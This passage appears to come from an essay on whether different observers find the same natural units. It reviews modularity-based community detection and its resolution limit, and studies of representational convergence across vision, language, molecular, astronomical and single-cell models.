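Here L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends at its members, counting a link twice if both ends are in the group.

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that the best score can hide obvious groups. They imagined a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next clique. A clique therefore has 10 internal links and 22 link ends, and the ring has 330 links altogether. Treating the cliques separately gives

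Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876.

A pair of neighbouring cliques has 21 internal links and 44 link ends, so merging them in pairs gives

Q = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888.

An algorithm that maximises modularity will therefore return pairs of cliques rather than single cliques. There are two ways to pair the cliques around the ring, depending on where you start, and both have a modularity of 0.888, so two observers could run the same algorithm on the same data and disagree about every pair.

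If the ring had 20 cliques, treating them separately would give a higher modularity score than merging neighbouring pairs. The higher-scoring division changes at 22 cliques, so whether two neighbouring cliques count as one unit depends on how many other cliques are in the ring. More generally, modularity can merge two groups joined by a single link if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network. In a telephone network with 85.8 million links, this threshold is about 6,500 links, far more than any household contains.

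Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each group for smaller ones. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) did this automatically for a ring of 24 cliques. In all three runs, the first split left several cliques merged, and the second separated them correctly. Another approach is to use a score that meets the formal definition of being free of the resolution limit. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that this definition is too broad. A method that returns each connected part of a network as one group would satisfy it, but would report the whole ring as a single group.

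*Markov stability* makes the scale explicit. It uses a walker that follows a random link at each step. *Stability of graph communities across time scales* (2008) scores a division by the probability that the walker is in its starting group after t steps, minus the probability expected by chance. For one step, this score is the same as modularity. If each group is a single clique, the probabilities are 10/11 and 1/30, and the score is 0.876. If each group is a pair of cliques, the probabilities are 21/22 and 1/15, and the score is 0.888.

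A version with continuous time allows walks shorter than one average step. For walks of half a step, the separate cliques score best. After 20 steps, the walker has usually left its original clique but is probably still nearby, and groups of about five cliques score best.

The size of the best unit depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. The walker's starting clique is good evidence of where it will be after one step, but after 20 steps only its rough position on the ring is still predictable. Widening the buffer had a similar effect in the magnet, where local energy faded before magnetisation did.

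*The stability of a graph partition* (2013) recommends choosing the walk length t by looking for divisions that remain the best over a wide range of lengths and survive small changes to the network. *Urban Analytics* (2017) describes a hierarchical network with two such divisions, into 25 communities and into 5. Observers with slightly different horizons would agree on these units, which supports Wentworth's expectation that natural abstractions are discrete. The ring offers less support, because above the level of single cliques the best group grows gradually as the walk gets longer.

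### Regions in calls and banknotes

Ratti, Sobolevsky and colleagues (2010), in *Redrawing the Map of Great Britain from a Network of Human Interactions*, searched for communities in 12 billion landline calls made over one month. They grouped the 20.8 million nodes connected by these calls into 3,042 squares, each 9.5 kilometres wide, and weighted the links between squares by total call time. They maximised modularity without giving the algorithm data on which squares were next to each other.

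After some fine-tuning, the groups formed compact regions on the map, with a modularity of 0.60. On average, about 80% of the squares in an official region fell within the matching telephone region. Scotland stood out clearly, with 77% of its call time staying inside it, compared with 37% in a random network. Wales became part of regions dominated by the cities of the West Midlands. Different algorithms divided sparsely populated areas differently but produced the same 11 cores, which contained 85% of the population.

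Ratti and colleagues expected the match with official borders, because borders and habits of communication have shaped each other for centuries. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an observer without political maps would find the same divisions for reasons independent of those borders. *Mapping the cultural divides of England and Wales* (2023) adds that one month of calls can't show that the regions are stable, and that the regions could be an artefact of the data.

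In *The Structure of Borders in a Small World* (2010), Thiemann, Theis and colleagues used the movements of 11.8 million banknotes in the United States, which people had reported on a website. They measured the flow of notes between 3,109 counties and searched for divisions with high modularity. Many maps scored almost equally well, so they overlaid 1,000 of them, most with around 13 regions, and looked for borders that recurred.

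The match was much looser than in Britain. About 44% of state borders coincided with borders in the banknote data, while 64% of the borders in the data weren't state borders. The strongest border in the data ran along the Appalachian Mountains and through Pennsylvania, separating Pittsburgh from Philadelphia. When the researchers removed short-distance links, only three large regions remained, and their borders didn't overlap significantly with the original ones. An observer that registers only long journeys would therefore divide the same country differently.

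Later studies extended the method to other places and sensors. *Delineating Geographical Regions with Networks of Human Interactions* (Sobolevsky, Szell and colleagues, 2013) analysed telephone data from seven countries in Europe, Asia and Africa, and again found compact regions similar in size and number to political ones. *Spatial Fingerprints of Community Structure in Human Interaction Network* (Kallus, Barankai and colleagues, 2015) applied modularity to the online ties of 5.8 million social network users whose locations were known.

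The most direct comparison of two sensors is Coscia and Hausmann's (2015) *Evidence That Calls-Based and Mobility Networks Are Isomorphic*, which used six months of Colombian mobile phone data to build one network from calls and another from people's movements. The call network looked like a coarser version of the movement network because calls fall off less steeply with distance than journeys do. After the researchers corrected for this, the two networks were almost indistinguishable. Observers of calls and of journeys may therefore find much the same structure at different levels of detail, at least when both record the same population.

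None of these studies could have discovered persons, since the researchers had already combined their data into squares, counties or other areas. Payment records can keep accounts separate, but the groups found in them needn't be enclosures. *Money flow network among firms' accounts in a regional bank of Japan* (2021) examined 30,613 accounts and the 280,864 links between them. All but 388 accounts belonged to a single connected network, so connectedness alone barely divides the accounts into units. The study sorted accounts by their place in the flow of money. Some belonged to a core in which money can circulate back to where it started, and others lay upstream or downstream of that core. Two accounts in the same category may have no dealings with each other.

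Official borders are also a questionable test of these algorithms. *Community detection in networks by dynamical optimal transport formulation* cautions that a mismatch between detected communities and known labels doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm failed, because the two may reflect different aspects of the data. In 2017, Leto Peel, Daniel Larremore and Aaron Clauset proved that no community detection method is best for all networks. If every possible grouping of the nodes is equally likely to be the correct one, all methods have the same average accuracy. In real networks, some groupings are more likely than others, so one method can outperform another, but only if its assumptions suit those networks.

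The right assumptions also depend on the purpose. *A Comparative Analysis of Community Detection Algorithms on Artificial Networks* notes that different research questions may require different definitions of a community. For example, a transport planner and a charity that helps isolated people could use the same phone call records. The planner might want regions that contain most journeys, but the charity would need to find the phones that hardly anyone calls, which a map of regions would hide.

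## Comparisons of networks trained on images and text

A community detection algorithm finds groups because its designer chose a score that rewards grouping. A neural network trained to predict text or recognise photographs is not scored on grouping, so any units it represents are probably there because they help with its task.

A network turns each item into a *representation*, a list of internal numbers. To compare two networks, researchers check which items each network gives similar representations. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the third number in one network's list has no particular relation to the third in the other's, and the lists may differ in length.

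### Measuring agreement

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* compares a vision network given n photographs with a language model given their captions. In each network, the nearest neighbours of each captioned photograph are the k others with the most similar representations. The score is the average number of neighbours that the two networks share, divided by k. If three of a beagle's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the beagle scores 0.3.

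Two unrelated networks share a few neighbours by chance. Each neighbour on one network's list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other's, so this is the expected score. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.0098, or roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of items instead. A researcher makes a table for each network of how similar each item is to every other, subtracts the averages from both tables, and measures how closely the tables match. A score of 1 means the networks arrange all the items identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

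### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects. If the hypothesis is true, it strongly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images would be converging despite receiving entirely different inputs.

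Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that could solve more of 19 other visual tasks were more alike than networks that could solve few. They also compared language models with vision networks on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Longer captions also improved the match. The vision network CLIP, which learns from captions, agreed with language models more than the other vision networks did, but this agreement fell after CLIP was trained further to classify images.

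A smaller study estimated the similarity of colours from how often they appear within a few pixels of each other in photographs. The resulting arrangement of colours resembled both human colour perception and the way language models arrange 20 colour words.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can support all of them, which is close to Dalla Riva's argument about shared encodings. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Third, training favours simple solutions.

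They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence comes from exactly one event. A network that learns to tell which observations occur close together will then, under mild conditions, measure the similarity of two observations a and b by their *pointwise mutual information*, up to a constant:

PMI(a,b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

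If red and orange occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂4 = 2 bits. The PMI is the same for a network trained on the colours as for one trained on their names, provided that pictures and words correspond one to one. They don't with a black-and-white camera, which may produce the same picture of a red apple and a green one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the word "apple" doesn't reveal the colour either.

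Their highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They expect networks to agree only as far as their inputs share information, but they aren't sure this limit matters in practice. Their argument covers only systems that do well at many tasks, since a narrow system may find shortcuts. They also note that developers often try to make systems that imitate people, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

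### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks get higher scores without being more alike. The first is width, the number of numbers in each representation. For two networks that produce unrelated random numbers, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, this gives:

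| Width | CKA between unrelated networks | Nearest-neighbour score between unrelated networks (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

The second is depth. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. A vision network with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than the best of 50.

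Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find the scores that chance alone produces. The threshold is the score that only 5% of these exceed. Scores below it count as zero, and higher scores are rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. For instance, if the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

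They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' procedure. Before correction, CKA rose steadily with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). After correction, the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, mattered.

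The networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on the same neighbours for each item. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with identical overall arrangements of items would also have identical neighbours.

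Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbours might match when distances don't. They model a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, plus noise. An object's attributes are the same for every network, but the directions and weights differ. A beagle and a poodle share many attributes, such as being furry and being pets, so they are close in any network that encodes these attributes well. The distance between them can still differ between networks if one gives more weight to fur and another to being a pet.

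In support of this model, they found that extracting a few active features from each representation often increased agreement between networks. Networks also agreed more on common words, which appear more often in their training data. They dispute part of Gröger and colleagues' explanation of width's effect, because real representations are far from random. In their view, wider networks can also agree more because they have room to keep different attributes from interfering with one another.

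### Enlarging the comparison set

The nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very near. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a particular car may just be another car. Among millions of pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, so the two networks can pick different items that are both good matches.

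Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and searching for their neighbours in larger and larger sets. The score for k = 10 between the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Chance scores also fall as the set grows, so 0.008 is still far above chance, but at that score the two networks share one neighbour for every 12 or 13 queries. Most of the surviving matches in the paper's illustrated examples were near-duplicate pictures that the filter had missed.

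Using more data does not by itself explain the decline. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when k grew with the set so that each list always contained the nearest 1% of items, which is 150,000 items in a set of 15 million.

This is why Koepke and colleagues think that Gröger and colleagues' two findings, the local agreement that survived correction and the global agreement that vanished, reflect the same coarse overlap. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also the nearest 1%, so the local score tests little more than whether two networks put an item in the same broad category. Networks that sort items into the same categories will share some neighbours in a small set, even if their overall arrangements differ. If the networks agreed on genuinely close neighbours, their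 agreement should have survived in the larger sets.

They also checked whether newer language models continue Huh and colleagues' trend, using 55 models and the original 1,024 items. Agreement with vision levelled off as the models improved on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. These comparisons held the vision side fixed, so they don't show what would happen if both kinds of network improved together.

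Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had an AI system write captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but made little difference beyond that. With captions of that length, agreement between vision and language networks, measured by CKA, was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks. When they ranked all pairs of photographs by distance and compared the rankings, the figure was 51–58%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network have overlapping but distinct *Umwelten*, a biologist's term for the worlds that different animals perceive.

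In the ImageNet results with long captions, vision and language networks share a good deal of structure within categories as well as between them, although they rarely agree on the closest match among millions. When Koepke and colleagues compared rankings only within each category, agreement between vision and language networks was 77–85% of the level for two vision networks. When they reduced each category to its average, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, which is about the same proportion of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks.

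In the 2024 paper that proposed the hypothesis, Phillip Isola and colleagues expected differences between inputs to limit convergence, which may partly answer Koepke and colleagues' objections. But the levelling-off with longer captions suggests that the remaining gap comes from how the networks organise information, as well as from what their inputs leave out.

### Language models and world models

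Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models were less alike after training than before it, the opposite of what we would expect if training made networks converge. They gave 14 models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between the models was 0.864 before training, when their parameters were still random, and 0.612 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them diverge.

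The CKA figures may be inflated, because Usama and Chang didn't apply Gröger and colleagues' correction. Models of this size represent each item with thousands of numbers, so with only 800 questions, even unrelated random representations could have a CKA of 0.7 or more. Their nearest-neighbour scores are better evidence, because chance would give less than 0.01. These scores fell from 0.592 before training to 0.435 after. But two untrained models could have the same neighbours because both reflect superficial features of the questions, such as shared words. Trained models could agree less overall but more on the concepts that matter.

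The models also agreed more on questions that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a problem right. A shared model of reality should produce the most agreement where the models succeed, so the overall result fits the Platonic hypothesis poorly.

Another of their experiments tested whether models use the information they share. A simple classifier trained on one model's internal activity could predict whether another model would answer correctly. Removing the part of the activity that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. But the classifier was right only 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so there was little shared information to remove.

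Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* for networks that predict what will happen next. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Li and colleagues trained world models on five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope. In each model, one of several ready-made vision networks processed the camera images and stayed fixed, while the model's own *predictor* learned how the scene changes.

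The predictors' neighbours tended to become more alike over ten rounds of training, even when their vision networks had learned to process images in different ways. This similarity wasn't simply carried over from the vision networks, because agreement usually fell when the predictors first transformed the images, then often rose again as they learned. The exception was the predictor for ResNet, a vision network with an older design, which remained much less similar to the others. With longer training, agreement sometimes rose further and sometimes levelled off or fell.

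Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three layers of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. When the first layers came from a predictor built on DINOv2 and the last from one built on SigLIP, a vision network trained with captions, the joined model succeeded at 90% of maze tasks, compared with 100% for each original predictor. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Some other combinations failed almost completely at the harder task.

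The joined model is better evidence of use than a count of shared neighbours, because its second half has to use what its first half represents. But it is weaker evidence about observers with different sensors or goals, since all the predictors received the same simulated scenes and had the same task.

### From shared categories to boundaries

An image network that represents photos of dogs on snow and dogs on sofas similarly must rely on something the dogs have in common. If a language model groups the photos' captions the same way, both networks probably have something like a unit for a dog. Agreement on cars and dogs is therefore some evidence that learners with different inputs arrive at object-level concepts.

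But people had already chosen the objects in the training data. A photographer points the camera at the dog and keeps most of it in the frame, and the caption writer mentions the dog rather than the left half of the dog and part of the sofa. The images and captions also aren't independent views of the world, because each caption records what a person noticed in the picture. Even a vision network trained without captions learns from photographs that people thought worth taking.

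The comparisons also treat each photograph as a single item, so they don't test where the networks draw boundaries within it. Two networks could have identical neighbour lists for a picture of a rider, made up of other pictures of riders, even if one represents the rider and the horse separately and the other represents them as one unit.

*Representation* also has a stricter meaning in philosophy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about, which is called the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state occurs whenever a network is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a fox at dusk, correlation doesn't show whether the state represents dogs and sometimes occurs in error, or represents "a dog, or a fox at dusk". Similarly, a state that occurs with photographs of people could represent a body, a body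 with its clothes, or a typical arrangement of face and background. The paper suggests examining how a system uses its representations, as Li and colleagues began to do by joining predictors.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data become aligned, but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events. The 2026 paper objects that representations can't converge to such a distribution because it isn't itself a representation. The objection doesn't affect the measured agreement between networks, but it matters for whether that agreement is a sign that they have found divisions in the world.

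Two networks can also share a category without picking out the same individuals within it. Both can group pictures of people together without either identifying two pictures as showing the same person. Likewise, a model of payments and a model of phone calls might both separate students from pensioners but differ on which two pensioners are most alike. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on this kind of detail dropped when they searched among millions of items.

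A more direct test of boundaries would hide part of a scene and measure which other parts each network relies on to predict it. If two networks predict a rider's hidden arm mainly from the rest of the rider, and only slightly from the horse, both have found a boundary between rider and horse. Researchers could run this test on scenes recorded by a fixed camera, so that no photographer chose what to include in the frame.

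## Networks trained on molecules, cells, satellite images and galaxies

Even a fixed camera, with no photographer choosing the shots, is designed for human eyes. It records the narrow band of light that people can see, at a level of detail that suits them. Vision and language networks may therefore converge only because they all learn from human-scale data that people collected. If so, a network trained only on atoms or galaxies could learn quite different concepts, with no counterpart in photographs of dogs and cars.

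A defender of convergence can argue that narrow data produce narrow concepts, and that a capable system trained on data from every scale would arrive at a single set of concepts. But the combined data would still come from instruments that people designed, and concepts from different scales may not fit together smoothly, as Batterman argued about the ray and wave theories of light.

Networks might converge on the same boundaries because their data share a scale or because people selected the data. Networks trained on scientific data are a better test of the effect of scale than of human selection. A simulation of atoms has a far finer grain than a photograph, but chemists still chose which atoms to simulate.

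### Molecules, materials and proteins

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, which lists the carbon and oxygen atoms in the order they are joined. Others receive every atom's three-dimensional position, and most of these predict the energy of the arrangement and the forces between atoms. The comparison also included protein models and three general-purpose language models.

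String-based and coordinate-based models arranged the same small molecules in partly similar ways, though models with the same kind of input agreed more. Agreement between string-based and coordinate-based models exceeded the highest published scores for agreement between language and vision models, but the comparison is loose because the scores come from different collections of items. Protein models based on sequences agreed with those based on folded structures nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string-based and coordinate-based models did for small molecules.

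Strings and coordinates contain much the same information here because the molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so knowing which atoms are bonded almost determines where they are. This is close to the situation in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, where two observers model the same observables. Given the same strings, the language models, which were trained on internet text, matched the coordinate-based models about as well as the specialised string models did, which is more surprising.

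The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more closely it resembled the best model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are converging on a common representation of matter. But the test materials came from the OMat24 dataset, which was part of UMA's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 would tend both to predict its energies well and to resemble UMA, so shared training data could explain some of the trend.

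A similar trend appeared with small molecules, which most of the coordinate-based models hadn't been trained on. MACE-OFF, which had been trained on small molecules, was the exception. It predicted their energies well but represented them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think its solution works only for a narrow range of chemistry, since the best model on these molecules, a version of Orb V3, does much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied benchmark. The result also fits the objection about training data, because the model with different representations had also been trained on different data.

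On familiar materials, training data affected the models' representations more than architecture did. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more like OMat24 models with another architecture than like an eSEN model trained on a different dataset. All these datasets describe matter at the scale of atoms, so models trained on data at the same scale can still differ because of the examples in that data.

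The pattern reversed for large molecules unlike anything in most models' training data. Models then clustered by architecture, and nearly all of them produced similar representations that left out important chemical information. Networks can therefore agree because they miss the same distinctions. Usama and Chang's language models, which agreed more on questions most of them got wrong, may be another example.

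Across architectures, it took about five variables to describe how a model arranged the small molecules and about ten for the more varied materials. This supports the part of Wentworth's hypothesis about the existence of compact summaries, at least for the properties these models predict.

In *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, Li and Walsh (2025) compared seven models at the finer level of a single atom and its surroundings. They chose a set of reference atoms and described every other atom by how it related to the reference atoms within each model. This put all seven models in a common space, where their arrangements of atomic environments were consistent.

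Neither study tests whether a model finds the boundary of a molecule. The inputs already list the atoms, and each small molecule is presented separately. Edamadaka and colleagues also averaged each model's output over all the atoms in a structure, which removes information about which atoms belong together. A drop of water would be a better test because it contains many molecules, so the model would have to match hydrogen atoms to the right oxygen atoms.

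### Galaxies

Astronomers can compare observations of the same object made with very different instruments. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies observed by two ground-based optical surveys and by the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which records infrared light. They also used *spectra*, which give a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength.

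Of the families, only AstroPT (galaxy images) and Specformer (spectra) had trained mainly on astronomical data. The study therefore mostly tests whether networks trained on everyday pictures and text can represent galaxies usefully, and to a degree they can. The researchers fitted a simple linear formula, called a *probe*, to predict a galaxy's physical properties from each network's representation. One of these properties was *redshift*, the amount by which the galaxy's light has stretched on its way to us, which indicates distance. Larger networks generally gave better predictions, and AstroPT did no better than expected for its size.

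Networks from which the probes could predict more physics also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours. This was true even between networks that process images and Specformer, which was not trained on images. CKA, which compares the whole arrangement, showed no clear trend in most tests. In 21 pairs of networks, removing the directions that the probes used reduced agreement every time, whereas removing random directions didn't. The shared neighbourhoods therefore depend partly on real properties of galaxies.

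Features learned from photographs of dogs and streets also organise galaxies, which counts against the strongest form of the human-scale explanation. But the researchers had first turned the telescope data into three-colour pictures and compressed their brightness range, partly to suit networks trained on photographs.

Agreement did not rise consistently with model size. In the fuller version of the study by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, it rose in 60 of 96 comparisons between a smaller model and a larger one. For DINOv3, a family of vision networks, it rose in only 9 of 27. They had reported in an earlier abstract that agreement generally rises with model size.

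### Why shared neighbours don't give a shared predictor

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues asked whether two aligned representations are interchangeable. They examined every layer of 36 models and made 139 comparisons between surveys. In all 139, the representations shared more neighbours in at least one layer than chance would produce, even after allowing for the search across layers.

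They then took 31 of the models and 45,000 galaxies that both a ground-based telescope and JWST had photographed. For each model, they fitted a probe to predict redshift from its representations of one telescope's images and applied the same probe to its representations of the other's. They scored the predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true values)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. Within one survey, the mean R² was 0.50. Across surveys, every R² was negative. The median was −1.43, at which the squared errors are 2.43 times as large as those from always guessing the average.

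For example, suppose a network places each galaxy on a sheet of paper, with redshift increasing from left to right and size increasing up the page, and that the two properties are unrelated and equally spread out. A probe that reads the left-to-right position predicts redshift perfectly. The same network might give the second telescope's images the same arrangement, but rotated about the centre of the sheet. Rotation doesn't change distances, so every galaxy keeps its neighbours, but the old probe no longer predicts redshift correctly.

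| Second sheet | Neighbours shared | What the old probe reads | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same way up | All | Redshift | 1 |
| Quarter turn | All | Size | −1 |
| Half turn | All | Redshift, with high and low swapped | −3 |

Real representations have many more dimensions, and the second sheet may also be stretched or blurred. But a new probe fitted to the second telescope's images predicts redshift reasonably well, so the information is still there.

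These failures don't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees only that one observer's natural latent is a function of another's. That function could be a quarter turn, for example, and someone still has to find it before using one observer's concept in place of the other's. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately did not let the probe adapt.

They also tested whether agreement can identify the best layer to use. For each network, they picked the layer at which the two surveys' images of the same galaxy matched best, without using physical measurements. In all eight tests, that layer predicted physical properties across surveys less accurately than one chosen using the measurements, with R² lower by 0.06 to 3.62. Agreement on neighbours was largely unchanged after they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so much of it must come from something else.

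As with molecules, the researchers had settled the boundaries in advance. Borrell and colleagues matched observations that lay within one arcsecond of each other on the sky and cropped the images around the matched objects. In three of their four datasets, Duraphe and colleagues also dropped any object whose identifier appeared more than once. A pair of merging galaxies would be a harder test, because observers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as one object or two.

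### Photographs, satellite images and cells under a microscope

Few of the networks shown galaxies had learned from galaxies. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied the training images themselves. They trained three copies of one DINOv3 network from scratch, each on 10 million images of a different kind:

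- human-centred pictures from Instagram, street views and ImageNet
- satellite images with 0.6 metres to a pixel
- fluorescence microscope images of cells, showing structures such as the nucleus

The three networks had the same architecture, with 300 million parameters, and were trained without labels for the same number of steps. The researchers then showed them everyday pictures that volunteers had viewed during brain recordings. Eight volunteers had each viewed 10,000 scenes in a scanner that tracks blood flow, and four had viewed 22,500 pictures while sensors recorded the brain's magnetic field.

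For each network, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from the network's activity, then measured how well its predictions correlated with recordings for pictures not used in the fitting. The correlations were small on average. For a much larger DINOv3 network trained on 1.7 billion human-centred pictures, the average across the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, although the correlation at the best location reached 0.45. The researchers also tested whether the network's earlier layers matched brain regions and responses that come earlier in visual processing, and whether its later layers matched later ones.

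All three kinds of training image made the networks more brain-like on these measures, but human-centred pictures had the largest effect (p < 0.001), both in the first visual area of the cortex and in a region near the front of the brain. Since architecture and the number of images were constant, this is direct evidence that the kind of data affects which representations a network learns. Raugel and colleagues also found that the satellite and cell networks partly matched the brain in early visual areas, and they attribute this to simple visual statistics that all three kinds of image share.

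The experiment can't separate scale from the other differences between the images. Instagram pictures show people and their surroundings from eye level, framed by a photographer, while satellite images are taken from directly above and fluorescent cells glow in artificial colours. The test pictures were also unlike the training images of two of the three networks, so those two networks' lower scores may partly reflect the kind of collapse that Edamadaka and colleagues saw with unfamiliar molecules.

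Transfer between scales looks more successful in the reverse test. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced this type of network, compares a version trained on satellite images with one trained on web images. The web-trained version was very competitive on satellite tasks, including some that depend on tracing the precise edges of objects. But these tasks come with examples of the outlines to find, so they don't show whether the network would have drawn the same boundaries without them.

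Image resolution also limits what the satellite network could have learned about people. Seen from above, a person is about half a metre across, or roughly one pixel, while a house ten metres wide spans about 17. A network trained on these images could learn to represent houses, and so something close to households, but it would have almost no evidence of separate bodies. In the microscope network's case, a body is far larger than anything in the images.

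### Persons in single-cell data

Cells carry traces of the body they came from, so single-cell data is a better place to look for persons. A typical record lists how active each gene was in one cell. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines two networks trained on such records, Geneformer and scGPT. It extracts more than 107,000 features from their internal activity and compares them with databases of what genes do. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched known biology, such as genes that belong to the same pathway or proteins that interact. The features captured little about which genes control which others.

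The units in these results are smaller than a cell. The data already define the cell as a unit, because each record describes exactly one cell. To recover a person, a network would have to detect that many separate records have something in common.

There is some evidence that the data contain the necessary information. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) includes a test of whether classifiers can identify which donor cells came from, using features based on pairs of genes. The classifiers' AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification, was 0.85–0.87 for immune cells from 21 donors and 0.94–0.96 for lung cells from four.

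But the classifiers may have recognised the sample rather than the person. Laboratories often process each donor's tissue separately, and small differences in handling affect every cell in the batch. The classifiers were even better at telling which of two measurement methods had produced a record, scoring 0.96–0.99. The study treats all of this as leakage, meaning unwanted information that can distort its results.

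Biologists often try to remove traces of the donor so that a lung cell from one person looks like the same type of lung cell from another. *scTrilemma* (2026), for example, scores networks partly on how well they mix cells from different donors, although it acknowledges that differences between donors may reflect real biology.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) uses Liam, a network trained to remove the effects of donor and laboratory. Classifiers using Liam's output identified cell types with 97.7–99.8% accuracy in donors absent from their training data, about the same as in donors included in it. The study found no donor effect on their accuracy, but it didn't directly test whether donors could still be identified from the output.

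Researchers here have a reason not to use a boundary that may well exist. A doctor checking on a transplanted kidney has a different goal and would want that boundary. She needs to distinguish the donor's cells from the patient's, so a network that mixed the two would be useless to her.

### The missing test

None of these studies tests whether a network trained only on data from another scale represents whole bodies or persons. Researchers could test this with single-cell data by training a network on cells from several organs of each of many people, without giving it donor labels or pushing it to mix cells from different donors.

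They could then look for internal units that vary with the donor. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes a similar search for units that vary with cell type in tissue images. It sorts each network's features into the same number of groups, because a network with more groups would have more chances to match a cell type by luck.

A network unit that responds to one person's lung cells might only be responding to features of that sample. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that it also responds to the same person's blood cells, processed by a different laboratory with a different method. They could then disable the unit and see whether the network became worse at predicting gene activity. If it did, the network would be using the person as a single entity in its predictions, not just carrying information that an outside observer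 could use to identify the person.

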